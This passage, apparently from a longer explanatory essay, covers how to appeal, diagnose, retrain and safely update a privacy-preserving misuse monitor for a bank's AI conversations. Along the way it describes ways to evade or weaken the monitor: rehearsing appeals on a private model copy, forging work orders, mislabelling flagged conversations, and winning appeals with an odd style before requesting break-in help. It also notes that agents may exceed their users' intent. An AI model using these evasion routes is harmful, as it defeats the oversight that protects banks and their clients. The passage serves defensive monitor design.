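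4. The enclave records the appeal and its outcome in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. If the appeal succeeds, the model adds a few words about the change, such as "Corrected a misspelled name."

The log helps defend against people who resubmit slightly different evidence until something passes. If each bogus appeal had a 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 of them would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the log would typically show a long run of rejections before the first success, whereas an honest party would usually need only one attempt.

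However, the log records only official attempts. If a dishonest party has rehearsed on a private copy of the open model, the log will show a single successful appeal. A public log also lets outsiders see how often the parties to a plan dispute the monitor's flags, which a bank may not want.

*Auditor in a box* argues that this process can resolve nearly any dispute, because the flagged party has evidence to clear itself exactly when the flag was wrong. That seems too optimistic. An employee who asked about security software out of curiosity may have no evidence that curiosity was the reason. If a thief used an employee's key, the best evidence may be on the thief's computer. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic's monitoring also looks for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, and an employee may not know why an agent probed an internal database.

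A guilty party may also produce convincing evidence. A manager who is stealing data can write a false work order, and the enclave shows only that the model judged the document under the agreed instructions. To prevent forgeries made after the flag, the plan could require documents that a separate system had signed and dated before it.

The proposal also suggests that a good appeals process lets the parties make the monitor more sensitive, since people can clear themselves of false alarms. Suppose that 90% of wrongly flagged users succeed on appeal, and so do 10% of real violators:

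| | Present monitor | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 190 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags left after appeals | 144 | 171 |
| False alarms left after appeals | 100 | 500 |
| Recall after appeals | 72% | 86% |
| Precision after appeals | 59% | 25% |

The sensitive monitor catches more attacks, but 5,000 innocent users have to defend themselves and 500 of them fail. This may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but not if it closes an account.

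### Finding the cause from counts

The bank's analysts can help diagnose errors by sorting them into agreed categories and giving the engineer the counts. They might report that 410 of the 1,000 false alarms concerned password resets in Portuguese, 270 came from security training, and 320 had some other cause. The engineer could then write harmless Portuguese conversations about password resets and adjust the monitor until it stopped flagging them.

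Errors can be counted only in categories that someone has already defined, so the 320 remaining errors are still unexplained. The engineer could investigate them by questioning a model in an enclave. In Rowstron's system, the model can use tools to search the hidden data, and it answers only true or false. The engineer might ask whether most of the 320 conversations contain computer code, then choose the next question based on the answer. Ten questions that each halve the possibilities can distinguish about 1,000 explanations while revealing at most ten bits of information.

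Rowstron acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the ability of the model in the enclave. The system can send harder questions to a stronger model elsewhere, but that model's provider then receives some of the data. A bank that had chosen fully automated review to keep its conversations private would probably refuse to share that data.

### Inventing examples that resemble the hidden ones

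Engineers often discover a fault by looking at examples and noticing something they had not thought to ask about. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) proposes a substitute for reading the real examples. The engineer writes a rule for which examples to select, such as those the system got wrong. A program selects them and trains a generative model on them with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. The engineer then reads synthetic examples generated by that model.

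The researchers, who worked at Google, tested this on two bugs they had added themselves. One bug, in a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the keyboard treated "Good day" as a single unknown word. An engineer would see a jump in unknown words without knowing the reason.

Augenstein and colleagues used posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in place of private messages. They trained a model only on the unknown words. Without the bug, the words it was most likely to generate were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, they included "i have", "i am" and "you can", whose spaces revealed the problem. The privacy guarantee was weak, with an ε of 9.22.

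The other bug, in a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, swapped light and dark on half of the phones. The researchers trained one image generator on data from users for whom the app worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were crude, but the obvious difference between the two sets revealed the bug. *GS-WGAN* (2020) repeated the task with a different kind of generator, and the bug was again easy to see.

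The handwriting test had only 3,400 simulated users and added so little noise that ε was about 10 million, which is no protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that an app with 2 million users could produce images of the same quality with an ε between 1.5 and 2.4, because each person would have much less influence on the average. The calculation seems sound, but few customers of an AI company have that many users.

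They also acknowledged that generators need to get better at reproducing faults that affect only a small part of the data. This is a serious limitation for a misuse monitor. Differential privacy would tend to hide 40 missed conversations among a million, and a program can't train on the misses until someone has identified them. The method suits false alarms better, especially if many customers contribute.

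### Letting real messages vote on invented ones

Language models have since made it possible to invent whole messages. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) reports that further training a language model with differential privacy produces the best synthetic text, given enough private data and computing power. Private evolution takes less computing power and needs only ordinary access to a language model. As *MAPLE* (2026) describes it, each private text counts as a vote for the invented text it most resembles, a program adds noise to the vote counts, and the language model writes variations on the winners for another round.

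In 2025, Apple described a similar system for improving its email summaries. Apple writes a large set of messages without looking at anyone's email, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and sends back a noisy signal indicating the closest match. Apple learns which messages are chosen most often, but not which one any particular device chose. If the tennis message is chosen often, the next round might include a similar message about soccer.

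An engineer could use the same approach to investigate the bank's false alarms. The engineer would invent several hundred harmless conversations, and a program in the bank's storage would match each false alarm to the closest one. If most false alarms matched invented questions about resetting passwords, the engineer would have readable examples of the problem. The program should also allow "none of these" as a result, because otherwise every false alarm would count in favour of some explanation, however poor the match.

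The votes favour common problems. A related Apple system that finds popular requests for custom emoji can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it. *MAPLE* warns that private evolution can also fail when the private data differs greatly from the language model's training data. A bank's internal jargon or a new kind of attack could cause this problem.

Synthetic data can still contain secrets, because the model that generates it may memorise its training data and repeat it. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is inherently private, and recommend testing it for leaks before use. If the data has a formal privacy guarantee, engineers can train any number of new monitors on it without further loss of privacy, provided they do not go back to the original conversations.

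### Retraining the monitor where the data is

The engineer may be able to fix the monitor by changing its instructions or training it on invented conversations. If that is not enough, the monitor can learn from the real conversations without them leaving the bank.

In federated learning, each participant downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes. A central server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round. Because the changes can reveal something about the data, Augenstein and colleagues cap each participant's contribution and add noise to the average. The standard deviation of the noise in each of the model's weights is

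z × S / n

where S is the cap, n is the number of participants in the round and z is a setting that determines the strength of the privacy guarantee. With their values for a large app (S = 0.1, z = 1 and n = 1,000), the noise is 0.0001. With 20 banks instead of 1,000 phones, it would be 0.005, or 50 times as much.

That difference could ruin the monitor. In a model with a million weights, the total noise in one round would be about as large as the largest possible average change if 1,000 phones took part, and 50 times as large as that change if 20 banks did. Some of the noise cancels out over many rounds, but 20 banks would probably need far more rounds than they could run, and each round also uses up some of the privacy allowance. Protecting individual conversations instead of whole banks would require less noise, but might reveal that one bank had suffered a series of similar attacks.

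The provider and the bank could instead train the monitor inside an enclave. The provider would supply the model, the bank would supply labelled conversations, and neither would see the other's contribution. But the trained model might have memorised parts of the conversations, so releasing it would again require noise. If it stayed in the enclave and screened only that bank's traffic, the bank would get a more accurate monitor, but other customers would not benefit. An auditor would also have to test the bank's version separately.

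Either method would require a new agreement with Anthropic's customers, because the company has promised not to train its classifiers on their stored conversations.

### False labels from the data holder

Retraining on the bank's data gives the bank some control over what the monitor learns. Suppose 30 of the 160 correct flags concern senior staff who copied client files, and the bank's managers label those conversations harmless. The training data then contains 1,030 conversations labelled harmless, of which 97% really are. The labels look reliable overall, but the monitor learns to ignore senior staff who copy client files. If the bank takes part in federated learning, other banks' monitors may learn the same thing.

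The cap on each participant's changes limits the damage that one bank can do. An independent reviewer with permission to read the conversations could also relabel a random 100 of the 1,030, and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30, though a single disagreement might look like an honest mistake. The provider could refuse to relax the monitor for any type of conversation until several unrelated customers had labelled it harmless.

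An attacker can weaken the monitor without filing a false appeal. The attacker could ask many harmless questions in an odd style that triggers the monitor, and win an appeal each time. Once the provider has trained the monitor to accept that style, the attacker can use it to ask for help with a break-in. Engineers should therefore test each repair on planted violations that have the newly accepted feature, such as a request for malware in the same style.

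### Testing the new version beside the old one

Before replacing the monitor, the bank can run both versions on the same conversations. The old version continues to raise alerts, while a program records what the new one would have flagged. The bank's analysts then read every conversation that either version flagged. They might find the following:

| Flagged by | Conversations | Real violations | Harmless |
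|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 600 | 130 | 470 |
| Old version only | 560 | 30 | 530 |
| New version only | 160 | 10 | 150 |

The old version caught 160 violations and raised 1,000 false alarms, while the new one caught 140 and raised 620. The new version's recall is 140/160, or 87.5%, of the old version's. The overseers can calculate this ratio without knowing how many violations both versions missed, because both recalls are divided by the same total number of violations. For example, if the old version's recall was 80%, the new version's is 70%.

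The test also requires little extra reading. If the analysts have already checked the old version's flags, they only need to read the 160 conversations that only the new version flagged. A result of 30 lost violations and 10 gained ones is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas three lost and one gained would mean little. The overseers then have to decide whether 380 fewer false alarms are worth 20 more misses. They may prefer to ask the engineer to find out what the 30 lost violations had in common.

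The signed plan has to allow this test, because otherwise the new version can't decrypt the bank's logs. The plan could authorise the new version to read the logs for a week and release only the counts in the table.

### Signatures, rollback and urgent changes

An attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which software it loaded, covers one exact program. If the monitor's instructions are part of the measurement, changing even one word of them requires new signatures and a new attestation. Each release should come with the new hash, a readable account of what changed and the results of the side-by-side test.

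The bank also has to check that the provider installed the update. Checking that the report is fresh rules out a replayed attestation, but the bank would still have to reject the old version's hash, because a machine running the old monitor could produce a fresh report too.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes a system that produces evidence tying each result to the input and the choice of model that produced it. It also checks the program while it runs, and the evidence is valid only if every check succeeds. If each of the monitor's decisions carried this evidence, including decisions not to flag, the bank could find and rerun every decision a faulty version made.

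The bank's conversations expire after 30 days, so they can be rerun only within that time. If a faulty version went into use 40 days before anyone noticed, the conversations from its first ten days would be gone. The overseers could shorten the delay by sending planted cases every day and agreeing on a result that triggers an automatic return to the previous version. Both sides would have to keep that version approved and ready to run, unless they had withdrawn it because of a security flaw.

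Some repairs can't wait for every customer to sign. Collecting signatures from a hundred customers could take weeks, and a new way around the monitor could spread in that time. The plan could let the provider add detection rules on its own within the categories the bank has already approved. The provider would notify the bank immediately, and the rules would expire after 72 hours unless the bank signed them. The provider would always need the bank's signature before adding a new category, such as political affiliation.

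The bank also needs a way to stop a monitor that is searching for something it shouldn't. If the bank holds the encryption keys, it can withdraw the monitor's access at once, though the provider may then deny the bank its strongest models until monitoring resumes.

A sudden surge of false alarms puts pressure on both sides to relax the monitor before anyone has measured the effect on recall. It would be safer to let either side suspend the consequences of a flag for a day or two. The monitor would keep recording flags in the bank's storage, where analysts could review them later, but nobody would lose access to an account in the meantime.
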